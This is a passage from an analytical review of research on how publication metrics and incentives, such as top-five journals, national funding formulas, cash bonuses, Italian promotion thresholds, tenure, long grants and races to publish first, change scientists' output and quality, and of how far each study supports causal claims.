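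Economists with three articles in top-five journals received tenure at a rate 370% higher than economists with similar numbers of publications but none in those journals, according to an announcement of the working paper *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* by CEHD, the research centre that Heckman directs.

The 370% higher rate describes how quickly economists who don't yet have tenure receive it, so it doesn't mean that these economists were 4.7 times as likely to end up with tenure. If an economist without a top-five article had a 5% chance of receiving tenure each year, a rate 4.7 times as high would give a colleague with three top-five articles a chance of about 23.5%. After seven years, about 30% of the first group and 85% of the second would have tenure. That difference is very large, but it is less than threefold.

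The top-five economics journals had an outsize influence even after Heckman and Moktan controlled for the quality of publications, according to *The tyranny of the top five* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of their paper. If departments reward the journal itself, an economist has reason to choose topics and methods that the editors of those five journals like. An economist would gain little by getting the same article into a more prestigious journal if departments rewarded only quality and good articles happened to appear in good journals.

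Such a control is only as good as its measure of quality. If it relies on citations, it can miss differences that experts would notice, such as how difficult the problem was. If editors at the top five journals are good at picking the better of two equally cited articles, some of the apparent reward for the journal is really a reward for quality. But if articles in the top five attract more citations because more people read those journals, an equally cited article elsewhere is probably better, and the estimate understates how much departments favour the journal. A cleaner test would compare economists whose articles a top-five journal narrowly accepted with those whose articles it narrowly rejected, since the two groups of articles should be about equally good.

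Heckman and Moktan argue that publication in the top five economics journals is an unreliable way to identify talent, because a substantial share of influential articles appear in other journals. This only partly supports the third claim, that the metric stops tracking quality, because it doesn't show that the measure was better before economists began to chase it. They also say that relying on the top five encourages careerism over creativity. Tenure records cannot establish this, because they show who was rewarded, not what those economists would otherwise have worked on.

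### What researchers think counts

Researchers respond to what they believe committees want, which may differ from both the written rules and the decisions committees make. Niles, Schimanski and colleagues surveyed academics in the United States and Canada in 2018 for *Why we publish where we do* (2020). They invited 1,644 people from departments whose promotion documents they had already collected, and 338 replied. About three quarters of the respondents had tenure, and just over half worked in the social sciences or humanities.

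Respondents rated how much various factors counted in their performance reviews on a scale from 1 to 6. The total number of publications had the highest average (5.40), followed by the number of publications per year (5.29) and the name recognition of the journals (4.83). The impact factor averaged 4.81 at research-intensive universities and 4.37 at those that mainly award master's degrees. Yet McKiernan and colleagues, who worked with the same collection of documents, found references to it at only 40% and 18% of these universities, respectively. Many researchers therefore seem to believe that the impact factor counts in places where no written rule mentions it. They may be right, since 65% of the respondents had served on a review committee, or they may be repeating what others in their field say.

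Niles and colleagues also asked what mattered to respondents when they chose where to publish, and what they thought mattered to their peers.

| Factor | Importance to respondents | Supposed importance to peers |
|---|---|---|
| A readership they want to reach | 5.02 | 4.60 |
| Prestige of the journal | 4.76 | 5.02 |
| Impact factor | 4.29 | 4.77 |
| How often the journal is cited | 3.87 | 4.57 |
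| Payment for publishing in certain journals | 1.94 | 2.79 |

The typical respondent claims to care more about readers and less about prestige than other academics do. If the respondents are typical of their peers, they can't all be right. Some may be understating their own interest in prestige, which is easy to do in a survey. Or they may be overestimating everyone else's, in which case academics could be chasing impact factors largely because each believes the others care about them. A department could correct that belief by telling its staff what it values, but this would do little to change people who want prestige for its own sake.

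Untenured respondents rated the impact factor 4.61 on average when choosing where to publish, and tenured respondents rated it 4.18. We would expect this difference if promotion rules drove the choice, since untenured academics have more to gain from promotion. But older respondents also valued the impact factor less, so the difference could reflect age or generation. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, but following the same people before and after they receive tenure would help.

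Niles and colleagues conclude that beliefs about promotion influence publishing decisions more than age, gender, tenure status or type of university do. They ran ten statistical models, one for each factor that might affect where people publish, and in nine of them at least one belief about promotion was a significant predictor. Because each model tested seven beliefs, about three of the ten would contain a significant result by chance if no belief had any effect and the tests were independent. Nine is well above three, so the association is probably real, but both sides of it come from the same questionnaire. Someone who cares about impact factors may assume that committees do too, and the association would then appear even if promotion had no influence on where that person publishes. Comparing the answers with the journals to which respondents submitted their next papers would show whether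 people who think the impact factor counts toward promotion behave differently.

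## Countries that paid or ranked researchers by publications

Natural experiments are a better guide than questionnaires to how researchers behave in response to metrics. Spain, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Italy all tied money or promotion to publications between 1989 and 2012, and many Chinese universities paid their staff cash for papers. No government assigned its rule at random, and the new rule usually covered all the country's universities at once, so researchers studying the effects have had to look for comparison groups elsewhere.

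### Australia's payment per paper

From the early 1990s the Australian government distributed part of its university funding by a formula, which at first depended only on how much outside research money each university earned. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and the government added publication counts to the formula in 1995. After some early changes, the formula counted four kinds of publication: books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. A book counted as five units and each of the others as one. An article in *Nature* therefore brought a university as much money as an article in any other refereed journal.

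Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculated what a unit was worth. In 1996 the government distributed A$32.1 million for 42,259 units, or A$761 each. In 2002 it distributed A$88.9 million for 26,877 units, or A$3,307 each. The total didn't depend on how much universities published, so if all of them had doubled their output, each would have received the same money as before. But a university that published the same amount while the others published more would have lost money. Many universities also passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it (Butler, 2003, *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*), so the incentive reached the people who write papers.

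To see how Australian universities responded when the government began collecting publication data, Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index into quarters by how often their papers were cited, and calculated the universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter. She compared how these shares changed over two periods of equal length, one before the collection began and one that runs into the years after.

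| Journals, by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

One would expect this pattern if researchers wanted more papers and didn't mind where they appeared, since the bottom journals are presumably the easiest to get into. Butler also checked several other explanations. Australia had turned many colleges and institutes of technology into universities after 1988, but these accounted for less than a third of the growth. Staff numbers rose no faster than before. The number of papers increased in every field of science, and in all but one it increased most in the bottom quarter of journals. Of the 24 universities whose output grew faster in the second period, 15 grew most in the bottom quarter.

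The best comparison is with Australian researchers outside the universities. Hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, did not come under the formula, and none of them shows a turning point around 1989–93. Any cause that affected all Australian science, such as a stronger economy, should have affected them too. They are an imperfect control group, though, because CSIRO was under growing pressure to find outside money and its share of world papers declined.

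Such comparisons also help to separate growth in publishing from growth in the database. In 2018 a group of Australian universities announced a "productivity boom" because the country's papers in the Web of Science had more than doubled between 2006 and 2016, while the number of academics had grown by a third. *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018) replies that the database had expanded over the same years, so part of the boom could reflect better coverage of papers that Australians would have written anyway. This problem affects Butler's figures less because she used shares of the world total, and that total also grows when the database adds journals. Her figures would still mislead if the database had added an unusually large number of Australian journals, but then hospitals and government agencies would probably have gained too.

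### Whether Australian research got worse

Butler's more famous claim is that the quality of Australian research suffered. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003), she reported that the country's share of papers in the Science Citation Index rose by 25% in a decade. Over some of the same years, Australia's rank in citations per paper fell from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. She concluded that these trends appeared to be driven by a growing culture of evaluation, in which universities earned money for papers with little attention to their quality.

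Growth in weak journals can lower the average number of citations per paper without any loss of good work. Suppose a country publishes 50 papers in strong journals, with 8 citations each, and 50 in weak journals, with 2 each, for an average of 5. If its papers in strong journals grow by 28% and those in weak journals double, as in the top and bottom rows of Butler's table, it publishes 64 in strong journals and 100 in weak ones. The average falls to 4.3, but total citations rise by 42%. When Butler's data came out, some Australians made this argument and called the figures good news. She answered that the government had meant the formula to reward quality, which a count of publications does not measure.

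Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer data series and found that Australia had improved both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research. Even when they reconstructed Butler's own data, they found hardly any evidence of a decline. In their view, if output-based funding affects quality at all, the effect is positive. Their disagreement with Butler is therefore about more than whether to look at the average or the total. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked how to explain the contradiction.

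Australia fell from sixth place to tenth between 1988 and 1993. Universities only began to report their publications in 1993, and the government first tied money to them in 1995, so the funding formula can't have caused the fall unless universities acted on it years in advance. *The performance of Australian science*, a Lab Online news report on an earlier book by Butler, also places the loss of citation impact in the second half of the 1980s. In the 1990s, when the formula was introduced, the citation rate kept pace with publications, but Australia did not regain the citation impact it had lost.

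Butler's defenders can argue that the formula was only one part of a wider change. Her 2003 article compares two universities that had adopted different research strategies in the late 1980s, before any national payment for papers, and universities can prepare for a new rule before it takes effect. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the case much harder to test, because if the cause was a culture of evaluation that spread gradually, no single year separates before from after. Van den Besselaar and colleagues face the same difficulty, because the further their series runs past 1995, the more other changes could have raised the quality of Australian research. Several researchers who commented on the exchange concluded that the evidence could not support a causal claim in either direction.

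The timing also raises a smaller doubt about the rise in output. Butler averaged over five-year windows, and the 1991–95 window, for example, mixes two years before universities began reporting with three years after. During the period she studied, a paper was worth roughly A$760 to A$1,090 to a university, and the jump to more than A$3,000 came after her data end. Either Australian academics responded strongly to a modest sum, which is possible if their own departments were counting papers, or something besides the money led them to publish more. It would help to check whether output jumped again after 2001, when the payment tripled and little else about the rule changed.

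In a 1999 ministerial paper, the government agreed with the critics that the formula had probably increased publication at the expense of quality, and proposed dropping the publication count. The vice-chancellors, speaking for all 36 universities that received the money, argued for keeping the count, and the government gave way. Publications nominally determined 10% of the formula money, but more than half of the universities, particularly the smaller ones, earned a larger share of theirs that way, and one earned over 40%, so many had a financial reason to defend the count whatever they thought of it as a measure.

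### Salary rises and cash bonuses

In 1989, Spain began paying individual researchers a salary supplement for articles in prestigious journals, roughly the top third of each field by citations. Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of research activity in Spain*, found that the country's output in indexed journals then rose well above its long-term trend, and Butler cited the result in support of her own. They attributed the rise to the scheme by elimination, after finding that other causes, such as investment in science, were insufficient to explain it.

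In *Overturning some assumptions about the effects of evaluation systems on publication performance*, Osuna, Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2011) challenged the claim that Spain's bonus scheme had increased publications. They compared researchers who took part in the scheme with a control group, examined alternative causes more systematically, and concluded that the rise could not be attributed to the bonuses. Spanish science was changing in many ways in those years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the scheme.

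Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 policy documents from 100 Chinese universities, covering 1999 to 2016. The universities paid between $30 and $165,000 for a single paper in a journal indexed by the Web of Science. The amount depended mostly on the journal, and by 2016 the average bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was about $44,000. On their own, these documents support only the claim that rewards follow the metrics. The practice continued openly until 2020, when the national government told institutions to stop.

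In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) compared the numbers of papers that researchers in different countries submitted to *Science* and published there during the 2000s with the dates on which governments and institutions introduced incentives. They distinguished cash bonuses, such as those in China, South Korea and Turkey, from career rewards and from funding for institutions. Incentives in general were associated with more submissions. Cash bonuses were associated with the largest increase, 46%, but not with a matching increase in published papers.

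The study is useful because the editors of *Science*, who chose the papers, had no stake in any country's bonus scheme. If a country's submissions rise from 100 to 146 papers a year and 5 are still accepted, its acceptance rate falls from 5% to 3.4%. Editors and reviewers spend time on 46 more papers, and the journal publishes no more of them than before. Submitting may still be sensible for the researchers. At a 2% chance of acceptance, a $44,000 bonus is worth $880 on average, which is a good return on the few hours it takes to reformat a finished manuscript, and a rejected paper can still go to another journal.

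Franzoni and colleagues controlled for differences in research spending, international collaboration and countries' representation on the journal's editorial board, but for little else. Countries that introduce bonuses usually have fast-growing science and want to catch up, so they would send more papers to *Science* anyway. Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test for causality, though they describe the effects of incentives in their conclusions. An increase in submissions without one in publications does at least fit an effect of bonuses. If these countries' science had simply been improving, one would expect both to rise.

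The Czech Republic's evaluation system gave credit for books that met certain minimum criteria. Broz and Stöckelová (2018), in *The culture of orphaned texts*, describe a strong rise in the number of such books, with universities and departments publishing their own academics' work. Growing budgets or better scientists could explain more articles in good journals but would hardly explain this rise, which suggests that the evaluation system caused it.

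### Italy's thresholds and self-citation

Italy tied promotion to metrics. A 2010 law requires researchers to pass a national qualification, first held in 2012, before they can become associate or full professors. In the sciences, the rules used a candidate's number of articles, citations and h-index, with the last two adjusted for career length. Candidates were expected to exceed the median for professors already at the rank they sought on at least two of these three measures. Self-citations counted the same as other citations.

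Self-citation is the easiest way to meet a citation threshold, because candidates don't need to persuade anyone else to cite them. It is also often legitimate, since researchers build on their earlier work. The question is therefore whether self-citation rose after the rule was introduced, and rose most among the researchers who stood to gain.

Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. After the new rule, self-citations increased strongly among assistant and associate professors and among scientists with relatively few citations, particularly in the social sciences. The comparison with full professors makes this better evidence than a national trend. They worked in the same country and fields, and with the same databases, but already had the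 highest rank, so anything that raised self-citation throughout Italian science should have raised theirs too. Full professors might still cite junior colleagues to help them, but these would be self-citations only if the two had written the cited paper together.

In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) compared countries by "inwardness", the proportion of a country's citations that come from its own researchers. This includes self-citations as well as citations between colleagues who agree to cite one another, which a count of self-citations would miss. If a country receives 1,000 citations, 200 of them from its own researchers, its inwardness is 20%. If these researchers then add 100 citations to their own and their colleagues' papers, it rises to 300 out of 1,100, or 27%.

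Between 2000 and 2016, inwardness rose far more in Italy than in the other G10 countries, a group of large economies, and Italy ended with the highest level. The rise came after the new regulations. Baccini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many Italian scientists used citations strategically. But only Italy had the promotion rule, and other things changed there too. Bratti, Cicero and colleagues, in *The effect of research evaluation exercises on research output*, study two national evaluations that Italy carried out between 2000 and 2015 to help allocate university funding. A national trend can't separate the effects of these evaluations from the effect of the promotion rule.

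Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) argued in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* that earlier studies had used small samples, or models too simple to account for everything else that affects self-citation. They used individual data on more than 15,000 Italian professors and a more elaborate model, and concluded that the response to citation-based evaluation was much milder than those studies suggested.

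The estimated rise in self-citation depends heavily on whether a study adjusts for researchers' output. A researcher who cites her own work three times in each paper makes six self-citations a year if she publishes two papers and twelve if she publishes four. The Italian rule rewarded articles as well as citations, so some of the increase in self-citation may be a by-product of higher output. Adjusting for output removes this part, which is the right approach for finding out whether researchers cite themselves more in each paper. A study that doesn't adjust counts it as gaming and measures how far the rule inflated citation counts by any route. That total should matter more to a committee that relies on the counts.

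If self-citation did rise mainly among researchers close to a threshold, the Italian case is also relevant to the third claim. Two candidates with the same h-index could have had different influence on other people's work, because one had raised hers by citing herself. The damage may also accumulate, because the medians came from people already in post. Candidates who qualified with inflated numbers would raise the threshold for later ones whenever the ministry recalculated it. Excluding self-citations would have prevented some of this, but not the arrangements between colleagues that inwardness also measures.

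### Norway's weighted points

Norway designed its scheme, introduced in the early 2000s, with Australia's experience in mind. Schneider describes the rules in *Publications or Citations*. The government wanted more research activity, especially more international publication, but it also wanted to discourage easy papers, so the scheme assigns each venue to one of two levels. Level one contains nearly every scholarly venue that meets basic standards such as peer review, and level two contains the leading ones, limited to about a fifth of the publications in each field. An article earns 1 point at level one and 3 points at level two. Fractional counting divides the points among the authors' institutions, and the government converts them into money once a year.

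Norway's weighting discourages salami-slicing, or splitting one study into several articles, only when the study could get into a level-two journal. Suppose a researcher's study would make one article for a level-two journal or two for level-one journals. In Australia, two articles earned twice as much as one. In Norway, the single article earns 3 points and the two slices earn 2, so her university does better if she keeps the study whole. But most studies would never get into a level-two journal, and for these the Norwegian rule also rewards slicing: two articles earn 2 points and one earns 1.

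Fractional counting removes the gain from adding names to a paper, but it also reduces the credit a university gets for collaborating. A Norwegian university that writes an article with a foreign partner, each supplying half the authors, gets half the points, though the work may be better than either could have done alone. This incentive conflicts with the scheme's aim of making Norwegian research more international.

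In *Responses to Output-Based Research Support Scheme in University College Dublin*, Ma (2018) describes the Norwegian model as reallocating only a small share of institutions' funding. Still, an indicator can matter more to researchers than the money attached to it if departments use the points to judge individuals.

According to Schneider, Norway's international output rose considerably after the reform, while its citation impact rose only a little. He regards Norway's goal of more international publications as achieved to some extent. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared Norway with Australia in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* and argued that Norway avoided a surge of papers in low-impact journals because its points took account of where papers appeared.

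*Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) replied that the article's own evidence contradicted the conclusion that Norway's model worked better, and Schneider and colleagues then said that they had not intended a causal claim. A comparison of the two countries could hardly have supported one, since Norway and Australia introduced their schemes about a decade apart, at different levels of citation impact, and Norway was reforming its universities at the same time. If van den Besselaar and colleagues are right that Australian quality never fell, there was also no Australian failure for Norway to avoid.

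Much of the research on the Norwegian scheme comes from the Danish Centre for Studies in Research and Research Policy at Aarhus University. Its staff also wrote the official review, *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014), which the Norwegian universities' association commissioned. These studies shouldn't count as independent confirmations of one another, though their shared origin is no reason to doubt the figures.

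### Denmark's copy

Denmark adopted the Norwegian model soon afterwards, before anyone knew much about its effects. According to Schneider, the Danish government had no particular goal for publication, and some of the people involved said they chose the model as the one likely to do the least damage. Denmark changed the model to give each contributing institution at least a tenth of an article's points. A university that supplied one of 50 authors would get a fiftieth of the points in Norway but a tenth in Denmark, which makes very large collaborations more attractive. Denmark also fixed in advance how much money went to each of four broad areas of research, so that medicine, for example, couldn't take money from the humanities by publishing more. As a result, a point was worth different amounts in different areas.

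The Technical University of Denmark complained that the scheme rewarded quantity in a country that already published internationally and had been among the top five for citation impact for decades. It wanted citations to count instead, and claimed to be losing money under the existing rule. Schneider tested this claim with about 8,700 science and technology publications from Denmark's eight universities in 2009. He matched 77% of the journal articles to the Web of Science and compared each university's share of the points with its share of the citations. High-performing universities would have gained from a citation rule, as the Technical University said, but it already gained more than any other university from the existing points.

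This result is about who gets the money and doesn't show whether anyone changed how they published. Schneider also notes a drawback of using citations instead. They take years to arrive and are hard for a researcher to influence directly, which makes them harder to game, but a rule based on them would mostly reward universities that were already ahead. To get a quick response from researchers, a funding system needs a metric they can influence, and such a metric is easier to inflate.

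### The cases together

Checchi et al. (2019) estimate the effect of performance-based funding in 31 countries. Output rose after countries introduced such systems, but only temporarily, and the share of papers in top journals hardly changed. This fits the Australian and Norwegian cases better than a story of either collapse or improvement. The rise may also have been short-lived because researchers first published unpublished work they already had. However, an average over 31 countries can hide large effects in a few of them, and the rules differ so much that the average describes no particular scheme.

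| Case | What the rule rewarded | What rose | Did quality fall? | How secure is the inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, from 1995 | Every refereed publication equally | Universities' share of the world's papers, most of all in little-cited journals | Disputed; citation rank fell before the formula began | Fairly secure for output, because other research sectors show no such rise; insecure for quality |
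| Spain, from 1989 | Articles in roughly the top third of journals | Papers in indexed journals | No evidence that it did | Weak; a study with a control group rejected the causal claim |
| Cash bonuses in China and elsewhere | Papers in indexed journals, with the most for *Nature* and *Science* | Submissions to *Science*, by 46% | Published papers did not rise to match, so a smaller share of submissions succeeded | Moderate for submissions; fast-growing countries may differ in other ways |
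| Italy, from 2012 | Exceeding the median on articles, citations or the h-index | Self-citations and citations between Italians | Not measured, but citation counts probably became less informative | Fairly secure that some researchers responded; the size is disputed |
| Norway, from the early 2000s | Points weighted by venue and shared among authors | International papers | No; citation impact rose slightly | Weak; other reforms happened at the same time |
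| Denmark, from 2009 | Nearly the same points, within fixed budgets for each area | No rise established | Unknown | No test of the response |

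## Tenure, long grants and races to publish first

Career events such as getting tenure happen to scientists at different times, whereas a national payment scheme affects many of them at once. A professor who gets tenure this year can stop worrying about losing her job, while an untenured colleague of the same age can't. If the pressure to publish changes how scientists work, their papers should differ before and after such an event.

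### Output before and after tenure

US universities give new assistant professors a fixed number of years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and let go those who don't. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) traced 12,611 faculty members in 15 disciplines. They focused on people who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, so that they could count papers for five years before and after. Publication rates rose steeply during the probationary years and typically peaked the year before tenure. Output then fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, but stayed close to the peak in the other ten disciplines, which generally organise research around laboratories.

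Tenure relieves less pressure on a lab head than on a mathematician. A lab head still has to win grants to pay her staff, and her doctoral students and postdocs still need papers for their own careers. Tripodi suggests in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* that collaborative teams and steady funding may keep output up. The difference in output between fields fits the idea that scientists respond to incentives, but it would also appear if a well-staffed lab kept producing papers whatever its head did.

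In every discipline, publication rates varied least between researchers in the year before tenure and spread out again afterwards. If everyone aims for the same number of papers, the paper count distinguishes candidates least just when committees rely on it. But the sample includes only people who got tenure. Excluding candidates with few papers would have narrowed the differences somewhat even if nobody had changed how they worked.

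Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, compiled a longer series on academics who passed through the top 50 US economics and finance departments. For their main sample of 980 people who received tenure before 2004, they counted papers fractionally from five years before tenure to ten years after it. They call a paper a "home run" if it is among the 10% most cited of its year and a "bomb" if it is among the 10% least cited.

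Brogaard and colleagues found that total publications and very highly cited papers both peaked around the tenure year and then fell for a decade. They also analyzed private and public universities separately, because private universities have more freedom to keep rewarding good work after tenure.

| Sample | Papers, first two years after tenure | Papers, next eight years | Home runs, first two years after tenure | Home runs, next eight years |
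|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −30% | −15% | −30% | −35% |
| Public universities | −36% | −16% | −43% | −44% |
| Private universities | −30% | −12% | −25% | −32% |

The chance that an economist's paper became very highly cited fell from 20% in the tenure year to 15% ten years later. Papers with very few citations became 35% more frequent between the second and tenth years after tenure. Economists who began at ten elite universities showed the same declines as the rest.

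### Why output might fall

Economists may publish less after tenure because they relax, which is the simplest explanation, but also because departments grant tenure to people who have just done well. Suppose that every economist has a 50% chance of publishing a paper in any year, and that a department gives tenure to anyone who publishes two years running. The people it promotes averaged one paper a year in the two years before tenure, and they will average half a paper a year afterwards, even if they work exactly as before. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, applied to tenure rather than hiring.

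Brogaard and colleagues accept that this explains part of the drop in the first two years. They argue that it can't explain the decline from the third year on, because the papers that won someone tenure would have come out by then. That is a good argument against luck with individual papers as the explanation, but the benefit of a lucky choice of topic may last for five or six years and fade slowly.

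Ageing would also make output rise and then fall. To check this, Tripodi and colleagues grouped researchers by how long after their doctorate they received tenure, and found the same break whether it took 6 years or 14. Brogaard and colleagues made a similar comparison among economists who took 5, 6 or 7 years. These comparisons account for ageing fairly well, but not for luck. A researcher who has her best run early will tend to get tenure early, so output will peak near the tenure year in every group.

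Selection also affects a result from Tripodi and colleagues about researchers' most-cited papers. Among scientists who were not on a tenure line, the most-cited paper could fall anywhere in the sequence of a person's work, as earlier research had found. Among tenured faculty, it tended to come before tenure. Tripodi and colleagues see this as consistent with the tenure contract bringing out people's peak performance. But researchers whose most-cited paper was still to come at the end of their probation were less likely to get tenure, and so less likely to be in the sample.

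Tenured professors also take on committees, advising and administration. Brogaard and colleagues reply that a busy researcher would drop her weakest projects first, so the share of her papers that are highly cited should rise, but it fell. This assumes that she can tell early which projects are weak. It also assumes that a good idea can become a highly cited paper without much of her time, which seems doubtful.

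### Whether security buys risk

Defenders of tenure say it lets people attempt work that may fail. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks after tenure, but their figures don't fit that conclusion very well. Someone who takes fewer risks should produce fewer papers at both extremes, whereas the tenured economists produced fewer highly cited papers and more that were rarely cited. Their papers got worse across the whole range, which lower effort or lower standards would explain better than caution.

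Greater risk-taking does not seem to explain the decline. Risky projects often fail to produce a paper, which lowers the count, but the ones that succeeded should then have been unusually good. Instead, the share of home runs among published papers fell.

Brogaard and colleagues also found that economists were no more likely after tenure to work with new co-authors or to publish in new journals or subject areas. However, they counted papers in only 51 leading economics and finance journals, so a tenured economist who turned to history or spent six years on a book would look the same in their data as one who had stopped doing research.

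Tripodi and colleagues, who studied a wider range of fields, did find a change of direction. They sorted each person's papers into topics by their shared references. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of faculty took up at least one new topic, about a third dropped one, and almost everyone continued at least one old topic. The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many researchers take up a new topic in any other five years. They also report that output on old topics fell after tenure in every discipline, including the laboratory fields, where new topics made up the difference. Part of this decline follows from the definition, because every paper before tenure counts as being on an "old" topic, while later papers can be on new ones.

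Their evidence on novelty is better. Papers that combined earlier work in unusual ways became more common after tenure, while papers in the top 5% for citations became rarer, both in number and as a share of output. Novelty also tends to rise over a career, so tenure may not explain the whole increase. In Gross and Bergstrom's theory, protecting scientists from failure encourages them to take risks but weakens their effort, and the two effects together would produce about this result.

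### Funding people for longer

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the security that long grants provide. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appoints biomedical scientists as investigators and funds the person rather than a particular project. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time and tolerated early failure. Most of their peers depended on the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, whose grants funded projects described in advance and had to be renewed sooner.

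The institute picks investigators who are already among the best scientists in their fields, so comparing them with the average grant holder would reveal little about the effect of an appointment. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and so looked equally promising. They used each person's record to estimate the probability of an appointment, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how the two groups changed over time. For example, if investigators went from four papers a year to seven while similar prize winners went from four to five, the estimated effect of an appointment would be two papers a year.

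By this estimate, the investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment.

The flops help separate the effect of the money from the effect of selection. The institute interviews candidates and knows about their unpublished results. If it is good at spotting people who are about to make a discovery, its investigators would pull ahead of similar-looking scientists even if the money changed nothing. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a committee good at spotting rising stars should not be picking people who go on to write more flops. Scientists who had started to take bigger risks would have more discoveries and more flops.

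This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the investigators' total output rose by 39% and their flops by 35%, so flops were no larger a share of their work. Only the top of the range grew faster than total output, with the share of papers in the top 1% rising by about two fifths. Either a good grant or a good selection committee would produce that result. An appointment also brought money and prestige as well as patience, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Awarding appointments by lottery among equally qualified finalists would settle much of this.

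### Races to be first

Scientists receive much of the credit for publishing a finding first, known as priority, through citations and prestigious venues, though priority is not itself a publication metric. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what structural biologists lose when a rival publishes first. Second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school. Scientists expect a much larger loss, guessing 59% fewer citations on average, according to a passage of the same article quoted by iSchools. If they hurry because of this expectation, they do so partly because they overestimate the loss.

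*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), by the same two economists, examines whether races to publish first make the work worse. Most fields have no good measure of quality, since citations also reflect how important the topic is and how famous the authors are. Structural biology has more direct measures. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, typically by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well it fits the experimental data and records the resolution, the finest spacing in the crystal that the experiment could detect. A model of an obscure protein can score higher than a model of a famous one.

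Hill and Stein also used the archive to identify rival teams that had worked on the same protein at the same time. Depositors report when they took their sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, as Matt Clancy explains in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from what a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.

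They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of 60%. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the resulting structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, the typical high-potential structure is worse than roughly three quarters of the low-potential ones. The 4-point difference may understate how much competition contributes to this gap, because teams that gave up before depositing anything don't appear in the archive, and scientists who can't see their rivals may hurry whether or not they have any.

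Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are worse simply because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for the proteins' complexity changed their results little. They also compared other scientists with structural genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, so the groups have much less reason to race. If difficulty were the only explanation, quality should fall equally steeply with a protein's potential importance for both, but it fell more steeply for the scientists competing to publish. This evidence is convincing as long as the genomics groups weren't picking the easier important proteins.

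In an experiment on scientists in several fields, researchers randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Respondents who believed they had more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. Statements about a hypothetical project are weaker evidence than behaviour, but because of the random assignment, differences in project difficulty can't explain the result.

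Most of the lost quality is eventually recovered when another team solves the protein again, usually through a completely new experiment costing around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on this repeat work since the archive opened in 1971, equivalent to about 19,000 to 55,000 experiments. Allowing for more uncertainty in the cost of an experiment widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. These estimates leave out the benefit of having each structure two months earlier, which could be considerable for a drug target.

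The fourth claim, that science finds out less than it could have for the same money, holds in this case. It is less clear how much the metrics are to blame. Hill and Stein quote Darwin, who died long before the h-index was invented, complaining that naming species after whoever described them first put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

### Haste, risk and quality

Tenure and a Howard Hughes appointment both protect scientists from failure, yet highly cited papers became rarer after tenure and more common after an appointment. Part of the reason may be that the institute reviews its investigators again after a few years, while a tenured professor can ease off. Study design may also explain some of the difference, since Azoulay and colleagues compared investigators with similar scientists who weren't appointed, whereas the studies of tenure mostly compare people with their own best years.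 Looking at universities that introduce serious reviews of tenured staff would be a way to separate the two explanations.

The structural biology results also make the rise in highly cited papers before tenure harder to interpret. If Hill and Stein had measured quality by citations, the rushed projects would have looked best, because they were on the proteins that people wanted to read about. Two structural biologists reported in 2007 that structures in the leading general journals tended to be worse than those in specialist journals. A committee that treats a prestigious journal as proof of careful work would therefore often be wrong in this field, though it might be right about the importance of the topic. Citation counts can't show whether assistant professors under pressure do their most valuable work or do their most fashionable work and check it less.

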